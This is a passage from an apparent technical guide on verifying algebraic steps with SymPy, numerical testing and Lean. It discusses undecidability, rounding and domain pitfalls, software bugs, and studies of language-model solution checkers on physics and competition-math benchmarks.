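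Rational functions, which are quotients of polynomials, also have a normal form. `cancel` always rewrites them as p/q, where p and q are expanded polynomials with no common factor, and such a fraction is zero only if p is zero. SymPy's `is_polynomial()` and `is_rational_function()` test whether an expression belongs to one of these classes, but they check its form without simplifying it first. For example, (y² + 2y + 1)/(y + 1) doesn't count as a polynomial until `cancel` simplifies it, and xⁿ with a symbolic exponent counts as neither a polynomial nor a rational function.

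The guarantee depends on recognising when a coefficient is zero, which is easy for fractions and harder for nested roots. For example, √(5 + 2√6) − √2 − √3 is zero, because √(5 + 2√6) and √2 + √3 are both positive and have the same square. To prove that such a number is zero, `equals` can compute its minimal polynomial, the lowest-degree polynomial with rational coefficients and leading coefficient 1 that has the number as a root. The number is zero exactly when this polynomial is x.

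Some trigonometric expressions also reduce to rational functions. If t = tan(x/2), then sin x = 2t/(1 + t²) and cos x = (1 − t²)/(1 + t²), so any identity built from sin x and cos x by ordinary arithmetic becomes an identity in t. For example, sin²x + cos²x = 1 becomes 4t² + (1 − t²)² = (1 + t²)², which `expand` confirms. A change of variable may therefore provide a normal form for an identity that seems to need heuristics.

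### Why some steps will stay undecided

No method can test equality for all expressions involving common functions. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can always determine whether E(x) = 0 for every real x when E(x) can be any expression built from the rational numbers, π, ln 2 and the variable x using addition, subtraction, multiplication, composition, and the functions sin, exp and absolute value.

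The proof relies on the fact that sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. This lets expressions with sines encode whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no algorithm can decide for every equation. Richardson used a result about equations with powers such as 2ˣ, so he needed exp and ln 2 to write 2ˣ as exp(x ln 2). It follows that no algorithm can always determine whether an expression is ever negative. Absolute value turns this into a question about zero, because |E| − E is zero everywhere exactly when E is never negative.

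Under Richardson's theorem, no program can confirm every true identity in his class of expressions, but a program with unlimited time can refute every false one. Every expression in the class is continuous, so if it is not zero everywhere, it is nonzero at some fraction. A program that evaluates the expression at one fraction after another, using more and more digits, will eventually find such a point. Better software can reduce the number of undecided steps but can't eliminate them.

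Most undecided steps in practice have nothing to do with Richardson's theorem. *Uniformization of embedded surfaces* (2016), a mathematics paper that relies on the commercial system Maple, describes a few expressions that the researchers had indirect reason to think were zero but could not get Maple to simplify to zero. Time is another problem. A comment in the source of `equals` warns that computing a minimal polynomial can take a long time in some cases, so a checker needs a time limit and should treat a timeout as undecided. With that limit added, this function produces the three verdicts:

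```
def compare(left, right):
    d = cancel(left - right)
    if d == 0:
        return 'confirmed'
    return {True: 'confirmed', False: 'refuted', None: 'undecided'}[d.equals(0)]
```

### Testing with numbers

Substituting numbers is faster than simplifying and works on expressions too large to expand. If exact arithmetic gives different values for the two sides of an identity at a point where both are defined, the identity is false. Agreement at a point can be a coincidence, as it was at x = 1/2 in the opening example.

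For polynomials, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds how likely that is. It applies to a nonzero polynomial P of total degree d when we choose the value of each variable independently and uniformly at random from a finite set S. The probability that P is zero at the chosen point is then at most d/|S|, where |S| is the number of elements in S.

With one variable, the bound holds because P has at most d roots. With more variables, we treat P as a polynomial in the first variable, x₁, and let k be its degree in x₁. The coefficient of x₁ᵏ is a nonzero polynomial in the other variables of degree at most d − k. By the same argument with one variable fewer, this coefficient is zero at random values with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If it isn't zero, substituting those values into P leaves a polynomial of degree k in x₁, and a random x₁ is a root with probability at most k/|S|. The two bounds add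 up to d/|S|.

Suppose the two sides of a false identity differ by a polynomial of degree 5, and we draw each value at random from the whole numbers 1 to 1,000. One test accepts the identity with probability at most 5/1,000, or one in 200. Three independent tests all accept it with probability at most one in 8 million. These bounds hold for any false identity of that degree, even one chosen to deceive the checker, as long as nobody can predict the values. The probability that a claim is true once it has passed also depends on how often the writer makes mistakes.

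Checking enough points can prove a polynomial identity. For polynomials in one variable of degree at most d, agreement at d + 1 different values is enough. For three variables, with degree at most 5 in each, a grid of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 points is enough. Without a bound on the degree, no finite number of points proves a general identity.

Fractions can become very long when the expressions are large. Replying in the same thread as Meurer, Richard Fateman described a method that avoids this by substituting random values and doing all the arithmetic in a large finite field, for example by keeping only remainders after division by a large prime. W. A. Martin used this approach around 1968, and Gaston Gonnet later did similar work. There is no rounding, and the numbers stay small. With a prime near 2⁶¹ and a difference of degree 5, the lemma's bound is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. The prime must not divide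 all the coefficients of the difference, since that would turn a nonzero polynomial into zero. The method Fateman described also replaced one expression with another whenever their values matched, which he suggested might make readers uneasy.

The lemma doesn't extend to other functions. For example, the claim sin(πx) = 0 is false but passes at every whole number. Chervenski (2015) started a developers' discussion of numerical tests, *Equivalence test*, in which SymPy's founder, Ondřej Čertík, explained that he samples fractions because whole numbers could hide differences.

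#### Rounding

Chervenski had proposed a function that substitutes random decimals up to 15 times and rejects the identity if the two sides ever differ by more than 10⁻¹⁵. He acknowledged that it "doesn't really prove anything". Its fixed tolerance can make it reject true identities and accept false ones. Near 1,000, neighbouring standard-precision floating-point numbers are about 10⁻¹³ apart, so a correct identity with values of that size can fail because of rounding in the last digit. The expressions (x + 1)(x − 10⁻¹⁶) and x² + x − 10⁻¹⁶ are not equal, but they differ by only 10⁻¹⁶x, which is below the tolerance for any x of ordinary size, so the function would almost certainly accept them as equal.

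A relative tolerance helps with large numbers. Mathematica, for example, treats two numbers of standard precision as equal if they differ in at most their last seven binary digits, according to its documentation. That allows a relative difference of about 10⁻¹⁴, but subtracting two nearly equal numbers inside a formula can produce a larger error.

Fractions are safer when the expression allows them, because the arithmetic is then exact. For other functions, the program can calculate more digits until the difference is clearly larger than its possible error. SymPy's random-evaluation routine similarly raises the precision until the result has more than one significant digit, and returns None if that never happens.

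#### Values outside the domain

A test value can also fall where the claim doesn't apply. *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions* (2022) describes this problem in a large online collection of formulas. To check their method, the researchers ran numerical tests in Mathematica on formulas they had already verified symbolically. When they examined the failures by hand, they found that Mathematica had returned "Indeterminate" in 74 cases and infinity in 5, which meant that the test values were invalid, for instance because they lay on singularities. A bug in Mathematica caused the other two failures. If either side is undefined at a point, a checker should therefore discard the point and draw another.

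A value outside the intended domain can also give an ordinary number and cause a false rejection, as t = −1 did for √(t²) = t. Similarly, arctan x + arctan(1/x) is π/2 for positive x but −π/2 at x = −1. Declaring x positive in SymPy doesn't fully prevent these false rejections. In the older source code, `equals` draws random values without using the symbol's assumptions, so it may test a positive symbol at a negative number if simplification hasn't already settled the question. A refutation should therefore include the point that produced it, so that someone can check whether that point is allowed.

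### A false identity in a model-written proof

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, a study that uses Lean to label the steps of model-written proofs, print a proof of an inequality for positive numbers a, b and c. With p = c, q = a, r = b, x = a − 2b, y = b − 2c and z = c − 2a, one step claims that

```
(p + q + r)(qr·x² + rp·y² + pq·z²) − pqr(x + y + z)²
    = b(rx − py)² + p(ry − qz)² + q(px − rz)²
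```

This formula appears in the proof as a form of Lagrange's identity, which expresses a difference like the one on the left as a sum of squares. The justification given is that it "can be checked by expanding both sides". The formula looks plausible, and few readers would expand it.

We can test it at a = 2, b = 3 and c = 1. Then p = 1, q = 2, r = 3, x = −4, y = 1 and z = −3, and the two sides are

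```
left:   6 × (96 + 3 + 18) − 6 × 36   = 702 − 216      = 486
right:  3 × (−13)² + 1 × 9² + 2 × 5² = 507 + 81 + 50  = 638
```

The identity is false. All the numbers are whole, so there is no rounding error, and a, b and c are positive, as the proof requires. We calculated p to z from a, b and c because choosing all six values freely would test a stronger claim than the one in the proof.

At a = b = c = 1, however, both sides are 0. They agree whenever a, b and c are equal, because then p = q = r and x = y = z, and every bracket on the right is zero. Someone checking by hand might well try 1, 1, 1 first. Each side has degree 5 in a, b and c, so the bound of one in 200 from the previous example applies to random whole numbers up to 1,000.

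The figure's caption attributes the error to a wrong coefficient in the first square. That is only part of the problem, as we can see by comparing coefficients. On the left, x² has the coefficient qr(p + q + r) − pqr = q²r + qr². On the right it has r³ + p²q. To get q²r from the first square, the rx in its bracket must be qx. To get qr² from the third, the px must be rx, and a similar comparison for z² shows that the rz must be pz. The correct right side is

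```
r(qx − py)² + p(ry − qz)² + q(rx − pz)²
```

At the test point, this equals 243 + 81 + 162 = 486, which matches the left side. Correcting only the first square gives 243 + 81 + 50 = 374, which is still wrong. Expansion shows that the corrected version holds in general.

The next step of the printed proof concludes that the left side is never negative, since the right side is a sum of nonnegative terms. This conclusion is true, because the corrected right side is also a sum of squares with positive multipliers. But it remains unproved until someone corrects the false identity.

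### Missing points and hidden choices

SymPy can reduce the difference between two expressions to 0 even though one of them is undefined at some points. It cancels x/x to 1 automatically, and its `cancel` function turns (x² − 1)/(x − 1) into x + 1. The fraction and x + 1 are equal as rational functions, but at x = 1 the fraction is undefined and x + 1 is 2. The check therefore doesn't justify a later line that substitutes x = 1 into the original fraction.

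A checker therefore has to collect the denominators before SymPy removes them. Calling `parse_expr` with `evaluate=False` keeps x/x as written, so a program can record the condition x ≠ 0 before simplifying. But a denominator can also be zero for every x without looking like it, as in the example x² + 2x + 1 − (x + 1)² from Wolfram's documentation. In Wolfram's system, dividing 0 by this expression gives 0 instead of an error, because the system evaluates zero times any symbolic expression to zero. A checker should reduce each denominator to normal form before dividing by it.

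As the earlier example of √(t²) showed, simplifying a root depends on what the user has declared. Declaring the symbol real, without saying that it is positive, gives a third result:

```
sqrt(symbols('x')**2)                   # sqrt(x**2)
sqrt(symbols('x', real=True)**2)        # Abs(x)
sqrt(symbols('x', positive=True)**2)    # x
```

Declaring a symbol positive lets more steps pass, including some that are wrong. If x is declared positive, SymPy simplifies √(x²) to x, so the step √(x²) = x passes even when the derivation allows x = −3, where √(x²) is 3. Each assumption should be one that the writer stated or that an earlier line establishes.

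According to the tutorial page *02 simplification*, xᵃxᵇ = xᵃ⁺ᵇ needs no extra condition, while xᵃyᵃ = (xy)ᵃ requires x and y to be nonnegative and a to be real, and (xᵃ)ᵇ = xᵃᵇ requires b to be an integer. SymPy does not simplify √(x²) to x because there a = 2 and b = 1/2, which is not an integer.

Over the complex numbers, roots and logarithms have several possible values, and software has to choose one. A consistent choice is called a branch. The usual branch of the logarithm gives ln(−1) = iπ, since e^(iπ) = −1. Then ln(−1) + ln(−1) = 2πi, but ln((−1)(−1)) = ln 1 = 0, so the rule ln(ab) = ln a + ln b fails. Some SymPy functions accept `force=True`, which applies such rules without checking their conditions. With this option, `expand_log` turns ln(x²) into 2 ln x even if x may be negative, so a checker should not use it.

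The choice of branch can also make a checker reject correct school algebra. A student who writes ∛(−8) = −2 is using the real cube root, but SymPy's `(-8)**Rational(1, 3)` is 1 + i√3, another number whose cube is −8. A checker that compares the two values will wrongly report a mistake. To match the student's meaning, the translation has to use SymPy's separate `real_root` function.

### Bugs in the software

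So far we have assumed that the software does what its documentation describes. Sometimes it doesn't. The mailing-list thread *Bug in factor() and simplify()* documents a case in which SymPy's `factor` changed the value of an expression:

```
factor(x**2 - 0.01*y**2)            # 1.0*(0.1*x - 0.01*y)*(0.1*x + 0.01*y)
expand(factor(x**2 - 0.01*y**2))    # 0.01*x**2 - 0.0001*y**2
```

The result is 100 times too small. The developer who traced the bug explained that the program first took out a factor of 1/100, leaving 100x² − y², which it correctly factored as (10x + y)(10x − y). It should then have divided the product by 100, but instead divided each factor by 100. The error occurred with floating-point coefficients that were not whole numbers, so writing 1/100 instead of 0.01 would have avoided it.

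This bug is harmless in an equality test that factors the whole difference, because a hundredth of a nonzero expression is still nonzero. But factoring only one side before subtracting would make a correct step look wrong, and could make a result that was off by a factor of exactly 100 look right.

Exact arithmetic can also give wrong results. *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems* (2013) describes research in which Mathematica returned completely wrong results. The calculations used only whole numbers of about 10,000 digits and polynomials of degree at most 60, so rounding could not have been the cause. The mathematicians still consider the software very useful, but they criticise commercial systems for hiding their algorithms and known bugs from users, which makes such errors harder to investigate.

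*Uniformization of embedded surfaces* accepts a zero from its Maple procedures as a true zero. The paper considers it unlikely that bugs in the relevant routines would have gone unnoticed, but is less sure about cases where Maple automatically determines which terms are positive and uses that to manipulate roots and logarithms. The only significant bug found was in the numerical evaluation of ℘′, the derivative of a function from the theory of elliptic curves, which was wrong for certain inputs. Inconsistent results appeared almost immediately, though finding the cause took longer. The paper takes this as a sign that other bugs would also be noticed quickly, but that argument works only if people compare results that ought to agree.

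After `expand` or `cancel` has confirmed an identity, a step checker can, with little extra work, evaluate both original sides at a few random points using Python's own fractions, without calling SymPy's simplification code. If the values differ, either the simplification or the evaluation is wrong, and the checker should withdraw the confirmation. If they agree, that is further evidence for the identity, because a bug in `cancel` is unlikely to affect Python's arithmetic in the same way. The comparison starts from the parsed formulas, so it can't detect an error made in reading the page.

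## What step-by-step SymPy checking achieves on whole solutions

In the examples so far, a person chose the step and typed in both sides. Systems that check many solutions usually use a language model to do this. The model divides a solution into numbered steps, writes a short SymPy script for each calculation, runs it, and compares the output with the line in the solution. If a script crashes, the model rewrites and reruns it. It then scores the whole solution.

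Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, built a checker of this kind and printed its work on a cosmology problem. The solution needs two integrals involving P(X), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For the first, taken from ν to infinity, the solution and SymPy disagree:

```
solution:  ∫ X·P(X) dX = σ²/√(2π) · exp(−ν²/(2σ²))
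SymPy:     ∫ X·P(X) dX = σ/√(2π) · exp(−ν²/(2σ²))
```

SymPy's result is correct, and the solution has an extra factor of σ. The second integral also has the wrong powers of σ. Both errors disappear at σ = 1, so a numerical test at that value would have missed them. The checker passed the other six steps, four of which build on the wrong integrals, and correctly gave the solution a score of 0.

### Where the model's judgment enters

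In the last of those eight steps, the checker reported a match between two different formulas. The solution's final formula, as printed, contains 1 + erfc(y), while the script produces 1 + erf(y). The function erf is related to the area under a bell curve, and erfc(y) is 1 − erf(y). When the problem's two constants, b and σ, are both 1, the formula gives 0.731 with erfc and 0.777 with erf. The discrepancy may be a typesetting error, but the script could not have caught a real mathematical error, because it never contained the solution's formula. SymPy's calculation was exact, but the check still depended on the model, which compared the two formulas by reading them.

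The script also fails to check one part of the step, the doubling of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model did the doubling itself and typed the result into the script, so SymPy only substituted for y and simplified.

A script can avoid both problems by testing whether the old and new expressions are symbolically equivalent. The model still has to copy both expressions correctly and decide which steps count as calculations. In this system, the model also decides the final score, because it is instructed to consider the logic and physics as well as the script results. *VeryTrace* (2026) separates these jobs more clearly by having a program recompute the calculation steps and a model judge the assumptions and deductions.

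### The TPBench experiment

Gao and colleagues tested their checker on TPBench, a set of 57 theoretical physics problems at five difficulty levels. They used the 36 problems in levels 3 to 5, which cover graduate and research-level work. For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions. A program evaluated every final formula at five test inputs and grouped the solutions that gave the same results. The checker then examined one solution from each group ten times and scored it by the share of runs that accepted it.

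The procedure selected the solution with the highest score. When solutions tied, as they did on 31% of the level 4 and 5 problems, the model compared them in pairs. This procedure ignores how many of the 50 solutions agreed, which is the only information majority vote uses. It can also reject a correct answer if the solution chosen to represent that answer contains a mistake.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's single attempts at the 11 hardest problems succeeded 29.3% of the time. Choosing among 50 solutions by majority vote solved 36.4% of these problems, and choosing with the SymPy checker solved 54.5%. No selection method could have solved more than 63.6%, because all 50 solutions to each remaining problem were wrong. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of problems.

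| Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 4 (of 14) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 5 (of 11) | o4-mini-high, level 4 (of 14) | o4-mini-high, level 5 (of 11) | Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 3 (of 11) | Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 4 (of 14) | Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 5 (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, average | 8.9 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Model judges whole solution | 10 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
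| Majority vote | 11 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| SymPy checker | 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Upper bound | 12 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 2 |

These models are now old, so the comparison between methods matters more than the scores. In the headline result, the checker solved six problems (54.5%) and majority vote solved four (36.4%). Even if the checker solved everything majority vote solved plus two more, it would win both of those extra problems by chance one time in four if the methods were equally good. At level 4, majority vote won by 11 problems to 10 (78.6% to 71.4%). Across all seven columns, the checker leads by 48 to 42, and half of that lead comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash at level 4. The columns are not independent, because the models attempted the same problems.

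On 20 of the harder problems from the AIME, an American school competition, the checker and majority vote each solved 16 with Gemini 2.5. With Gemini 2.0, the checker solved five and majority vote solved three. In the workshop version of the study, Gao and colleagues attribute the small test sets to limited computing resources and a daily cap on Gemini calls.

The checker divided each level 4 or 5 solution into 8.2 steps on average and ran a SymPy script for 83% of them. That leaves about 1.4 steps per solution that the model judged without a script. It considered 88% of steps correct, so it rejected about one step per solution. Gao and colleagues summarise what the checker could verify as follows:

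| Operation | Could the checker verify it? |
|---|---|
| Algebra with polynomials and rational functions | Yes |
| Standard differentiation and integration | Yes |
| Residues at poles, used in complex integration | Yes |
| Approximations and limits | Partly |
| General tensor manipulations, as in general relativity | No |
| Advanced path integrals, as in quantum field theory | No |

The last two rows show why the checker rejected some correct solutions. It marked advanced but correct steps as unverifiable and lowered the solution's score for them, in effect treating undecided steps as wrong.

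The improvement can't be credited to SymPy alone, because the SymPy checker also had different instructions. It had to divide each solution into steps and examine each one. In the second row of the table, the same model judged each solution ten times without SymPy, but was asked only for a yes or no. Gao and colleagues credit both the second look at individual steps and the scripts. Separating their effects would require a third checker with the same step-by-step instructions but no SymPy.

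### How much the tool contributes

The evaluation of MATH-VF, Zhou and Zhang's system that translates solutions into SimpleMath, compares critics with and without tools, which looks closer to what we need. The MATH-VF critic passes calculations to helper models that operate SymPy and the solver Z3. On solutions to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, its verdicts were right 92.4% to 95.7% of the time, depending on which model wrote the solutions. A critic without tools was right 87.9% to 90.6% of the time.

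The tool-free critic scored 89.5% on solutions by DeepSeek-V3, and 89.5% of that model's answers were correct. If a correct answer counts as a correct solution, accepting every solution would also have scored 89.5%. MATH-VF did better, scoring 95.7% on the same solutions. But the tool-free critic also read the original prose instead of the SimpleMath translation, so the improvement may come from the translation, the tools, or both.

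Better verdicts also improved selection surprisingly little. When the systems chose among eight solutions per problem, MATH-VF was 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate than the tool-free critic, and on one of the four models it was less accurate than majority vote (86.4% versus 87.1%). Using MATH-VF's criticism to rewrite rejected solutions raised accuracy by about three points.

Zhou and Zhang also tested MATH-VF on ProcessBench, which measures whether a checker can find the first error in a solution. MATH-VF had an average F1 score, which combines accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions, of 74.1. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model trained for this kind of task, scored 78.3. MATH-VF needed no training and did slightly better on the olympiad problems (76.1 against 74.3) but clearly worse on school-level word problems (77.2 against 87.3).

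#### Running the code

*AMTFV* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the tool's effect. It tested two versions of ProgCo, an older method in which a model writes a program to check its final answer. One version also ran Python and gave the model the results. Across seven model settings and 170 competition problems, ProgCo raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points without Python feedback and 4.7 points with it. The benefit of adding Python was inconsistent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ProgCo raised accuracy by 1.1 points without Python feedback but lowered it by 0.6 points with it.

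AMTFV, the system that Zou and colleagues propose, gained 8.8 points. It separates the mathematical request from the code. While checking an answer, the model pauses and states the context, the object to compute and the result it needs, and a second model turns this into a call to SymPy or another tool. In their example, a chocolate bar costs c and a vanilla bar c + 2. One person buys one chocolate and three vanilla bars, another buys five chocolate bars, and the proposed total is 8c + 6. The request is to simplify

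```
c + 3(c + 2) + 5c − (8c + 6)
```

SymPy returns c, so the answer is wrong. The correct total is 9c + 6. This tests only the final answer, but a checker could use the same request format for individual steps.

In another of their cases, exact computation caught an error. The problem involves adding up the remainders of aⁿ on division by 97, with a and n both running from 1 to 96. The original solution assumed that for every n the remainders add up to 1 + 2 + … + 96 = 4656. This is true for 93 of the 96 exponents, so a few spot checks would probably support it. It fails at n = 32, 64 and 96. At n = 96, every remainder is 1 and the sum is 96. Both versions of ProgCo accepted the resulting answer, 4608. AMTFV computed the full sum and corrected the answer to 4529.

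How much such checking helps depends heavily on the model. AMTFV raised DeepSeek-Flash's score from 44.1% to 61.2% with reasoning mode off, but only from 88.8% to 89.4%, or one problem in 170, with reasoning on. Most of the other correction methods lowered the score with reasoning on, because they changed correct answers to wrong ones.

A later system from the same group does check the solution itself. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a model lists the solution's key claims in order and checks each with SymPy, Z3 or its own judgment. At the first failure, the system stops and rewrites the solution from that point. The list also includes claims that a complete solution needs but may not state, such as the claim that no root is missing. Substituting the answers into the equation cannot show this.

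With four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, this raised average accuracy on 170 competition problems from 42.2% to 63.8%. The system corrected 152 wrong answers and made 5 correct ones wrong. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own work without tools, came second with 50.3%, just ahead of ProgCo with Python at 49.4%. However, on one of the models the new system used about 89,000 tokens per problem, while Self-Refine used 36,000. As with TPBench, the main comparisons in both studies also lack a control that runs the proposed system without its tools.

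#### Taking the model out of the check

The clearest evidence comes from *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026), which checks solutions with an ordinary program that uses no language model. The program finds equations in a solution while a model is still writing it, and SymPy evaluates both sides numerically, substituting sample values for any symbols. If the sides disagree, the program stops the model and adds a sentence such as "Wait, the line above is not correct", along with the two values. The model continues from there. If the program cannot evaluate an equation in time, it does not interrupt the model.

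They tested this on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts per problem:

| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

Each check took about 25 milliseconds of processor time, and the models wrote 6% to 7% more text. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points among answers where the checker found an apparent error and hardly changed among the rest, as one would expect if the interruptions caused the improvement. But the study does not compare these interruptions with ones at random lines, so part of the gain might come from telling the model to look again.

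For Qwen3-30B, the program found an apparent error in more than half of all answers, although only 38% of the model's unchecked answers were wrong. Even if the program caught 72% of the wrong answers, its highest detection rate for any of the three models, at least a quarter of all answers contained an apparent error but ended correctly. Some of these must be real slips that the model later fixed or that didn't affect the result. Others are probably false alarms. The program tries to skip equations that are meant to be solved, for instance when the two sides contain different symbols. But √(3x + 4) = 2 + √(x + 2), the equation Sangwin gave his students, has x on both sides, so the program would treat it as an identity and "refute" it at almost any value of x.

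False alarms did not cancel out the benefit, because the model could reconsider a correct line and keep it. They would do much more harm in a system that discarded every flagged solution. The main limit was coverage, since the checker found an apparent error in only 22% to 72% of wrong answers, depending on the model. The models then corrected 21% to 51% of those answers.

A system with an accurate checker can still do worse than the model alone. In *Grading the Graders* (2026), a model divided problems into parts, solved them, checked the parts with SymPy and combined the results. The SymPy component passed all 42 of its own tests. On a set of 20 problems, the full system solved 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the plain model solved all 20 each time, leaving no errors for the checker to correct. *Grading the Graders* attributes the lower scores to how the model divided the problems.

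### Integrals, where checking is easier than solving

Symbolic integration suits this kind of checking unusually well because an antiderivative can be hard to find but is easy to check by differentiating it. *AlphaIntegrator* (2024) removes the need for a separate check by having a trained model choose each integration step and a symbolic engine carry it out. The model can still choose an unhelpful step, but the algebra will be right as long as the engine works correctly.

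Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues (2026), in *Generate, Verify, Refine*, let the model propose a whole answer and check it afterwards. One of their examples is the integral of x⁷ cos(x⁴). The model's first answer and its derivative are

```
F(x)  = ¼ x⁴ sin(x⁴)
F′(x) = x⁷ cos(x⁴) + x³ sin(x⁴)
```

The extra term x³ sin(x⁴) shows that the answer is wrong and suggests a fix. Adding ¼ cos(x⁴) to F cancels the extra term. The system returns such failures to the model for another attempt.

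Definite integrals need a different test because their value is a number, and differentiating a number gives zero whether or not it is correct. For the integral of x² ln(1 + x) from 0 to 1, the model's first answer was ⅓ ln 2 − 5/9, about −0.325. Numerical integration gives about 0.184, which matches the correct value, ⅔ ln 2 − 5/18.

If a second attempt also fails, the model proposes a rewritten integral, and computer algebra checks that the two are equivalent before anyone tries to solve the new one. In one case, both the computer algebra system and the model had failed on an integral containing x³ and logarithms of 2 + x and 3 + x. The model suggested replacing x³ with

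```
(x + 2)³ − 6(x + 2)² + 12(x + 2) − 8
```

This is the expansion of ((x + 2) − 2)³, so the rewriting is valid, and the model could solve the integral in that form. The computer algebra system confirmed this useful step even though it could not solve the problem itself.

Belyy and colleagues tested the loop on about 1,500 difficult integrals. The strongest models solved many of them directly, but feedback and rewriting added verified solutions, and rewriting helped weaker models more. The researchers estimate that the full loop costs about $170 per 100 integrals with GPT-5.5 Pro, compared with $56 for direct attempts. With DeepSeek V4, the full loop costs about $11.

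### Choosing an acceptable rate of false acceptances

Many of these checkers produce a score, such as the share of ten runs that accept a solution, and someone has to decide what score is high enough. *Conformal Risk Control for AI-Assisted Mathematical Derivations* (Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Patel, presented at ICML 2026) describes how to set this threshold from data. Its workflow, CRC-Derive, lets a researcher choose a limit on the expected rate of false acceptances. The workflow builds on a general method from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024).

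The method starts with a calibration set, which here is a collection of steps that experts have already marked right or wrong. Suppose there are n of them, and a threshold would accept k of the wrong ones. The rule is to use the lowest threshold for which

```
(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α
```

where α is the chosen limit. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which applies the same method to final answers, gives an example with n = 300 and α = 6.5%. The rule then allows at most 18 wrong calibration answers to pass, since 19/301 is about 6.3% and 20/301 is more than 6.5%.

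The extra 1 accounts for the new item, whose correctness is still unknown. If it is wrong and still passes the threshold, it must be among the 19 highest-scoring wrong items out of all 301. If the new item is equally likely to occupy any of the 301 positions, the probability of this is at most 19/301. This limit doesn't depend on how the checker works or how good its scores are. A poor checker still satisfies it, by accepting very little.

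The argument requires exchangeability, which means that swapping a calibration item with the new one would not change the probabilities. This would fail if the calibration steps came from school algebra and the new ones from general relativity, or if someone switched models after calibration. Steps within one derivation are also related, because a wrong line affects later lines. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* therefore treats each family of problems, together with the model's output, as a single item. CRC-Derive includes a variant for non-exchangeable steps that adjusts as a derivation proceeds.

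Even when the assumption holds, the limit is an average over possible calibration sets and new items. The rate can be higher in a single batch or for one kind of step, such as those with trigonometry. The rule above also limits wrong acceptances as a share of all steps, so if the checker accepts only a third of them, a 6% rate could mean that 18% of the accepted steps are wrong. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) instead calibrates the average error among accepted outputs, which is closer to what a reader of those outputs wants to know.

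Karuturi and colleagues report that 185 annotated steps are enough for calibration. For a whole proof, they use the Bonferroni correction to divide the permitted risk among the steps, so a 10% limit for a 20-step proof allows 0.5% per step. Under the simple rule above, meeting that 0.5% limit would take at least 199 calibration steps, because with fewer, 1/(n + 1) exceeds 0.5% even if no wrong step passes. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, use calibration to decide how much of the beginning of a solution to keep, and send the rest for review. This suits derivations, where everything after the first error is suspect.

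In a study with 10 machine-learning researchers and 100 derivation tasks, the CRC-Derive workflow reduced the time to a correct proof by 41% and the number of propagated errors by 77% compared with manual review. Because that review was unassisted, these reductions measure the benefit of the whole workflow, not of the calibrated threshold alone.

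## Stating and proving a step in Lean

Lean has no command for checking a step. We have to write the step as a small theorem and then look for a proof. The earlier lines that the step uses become hypotheses, the new line becomes the goal, and every variable gets a type. Suppose a derivation contains the lines 2x + 3y = 12 and x − y = 1 and concludes that x = 3:

```
example (x y : ℝ) (h₁ : 2*x + 3*y = 12) (h₂ : x - y = 1) : x = 3 := by
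  linarith
```

`(x y : ℝ)` declares two arbitrary real numbers, `h₁` and `h₂` name the hypotheses, and `x = 3` is the goal. The tactic `linarith` finds the proof. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) treats a rewritten inequality the same way, with the old inequality as the hypothesis and the new one as the goal. Longer derivations require choosing which hypotheses to include. *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves the three earlier verified steps most similar to the current one and adds them to the statement.

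Side conditions are hypotheses too. In the step from x(x − 1) = 0 to x − 1 = 0, the requirement that x is not zero becomes `(hx : x ≠ 0)`. Without it the theorem is false at x = 0, so no tactic can prove it. If the written step claims that two equations have the same solutions, the goal needs a double arrow:

```
example (x : ℝ) : 2*x = 6 ↔ x = 3 := by
  constructor <;> intro h <;> linarith
```

Here `constructor` splits the equivalence into its two directions, `intro h` turns the first equation of each into a hypothesis, and `linarith` proves both.

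### Proofs of common steps

The corrected form of Lagrange's identity from the model-written proof is a polynomial identity, so `ring` proves it without any hypotheses:

```
example (p q r x y z : ℝ) :
    (p + q + r)*(p*q*z^2 + p*r*y^2 + q*r*x^2) - p*q*r*(x + y + z)^2
      = r*(q*x - p*y)^2 + p*(r*y - q*z)^2 + q*(r*x - p*z)^2 := by
  ring
```

The next line of that proof says that the right side is never negative. This is a job for `positivity`, which proves goals of the form 0 ≤ e, 0 < e or e ≠ 0 by working through the parts of e:

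```
example (p q r x y z : ℝ) (hp : 0 < p) (hq : 0 < q) (hr : 0 < r) :
    0 ≤ r*(q*x - p*y)^2 + p*(r*y - q*z)^2 + q*(r*x - p*z)^2 := by
  positivity
```

Each square is nonnegative, it stays nonnegative when multiplied by a positive number, and so does the sum.

#### Fractions

```
example (x : ℝ) (hx : x - 1 ≠ 0) : (x^2 - 1)/(x - 1) = x + 1 := by
  field_simp
  ring
```

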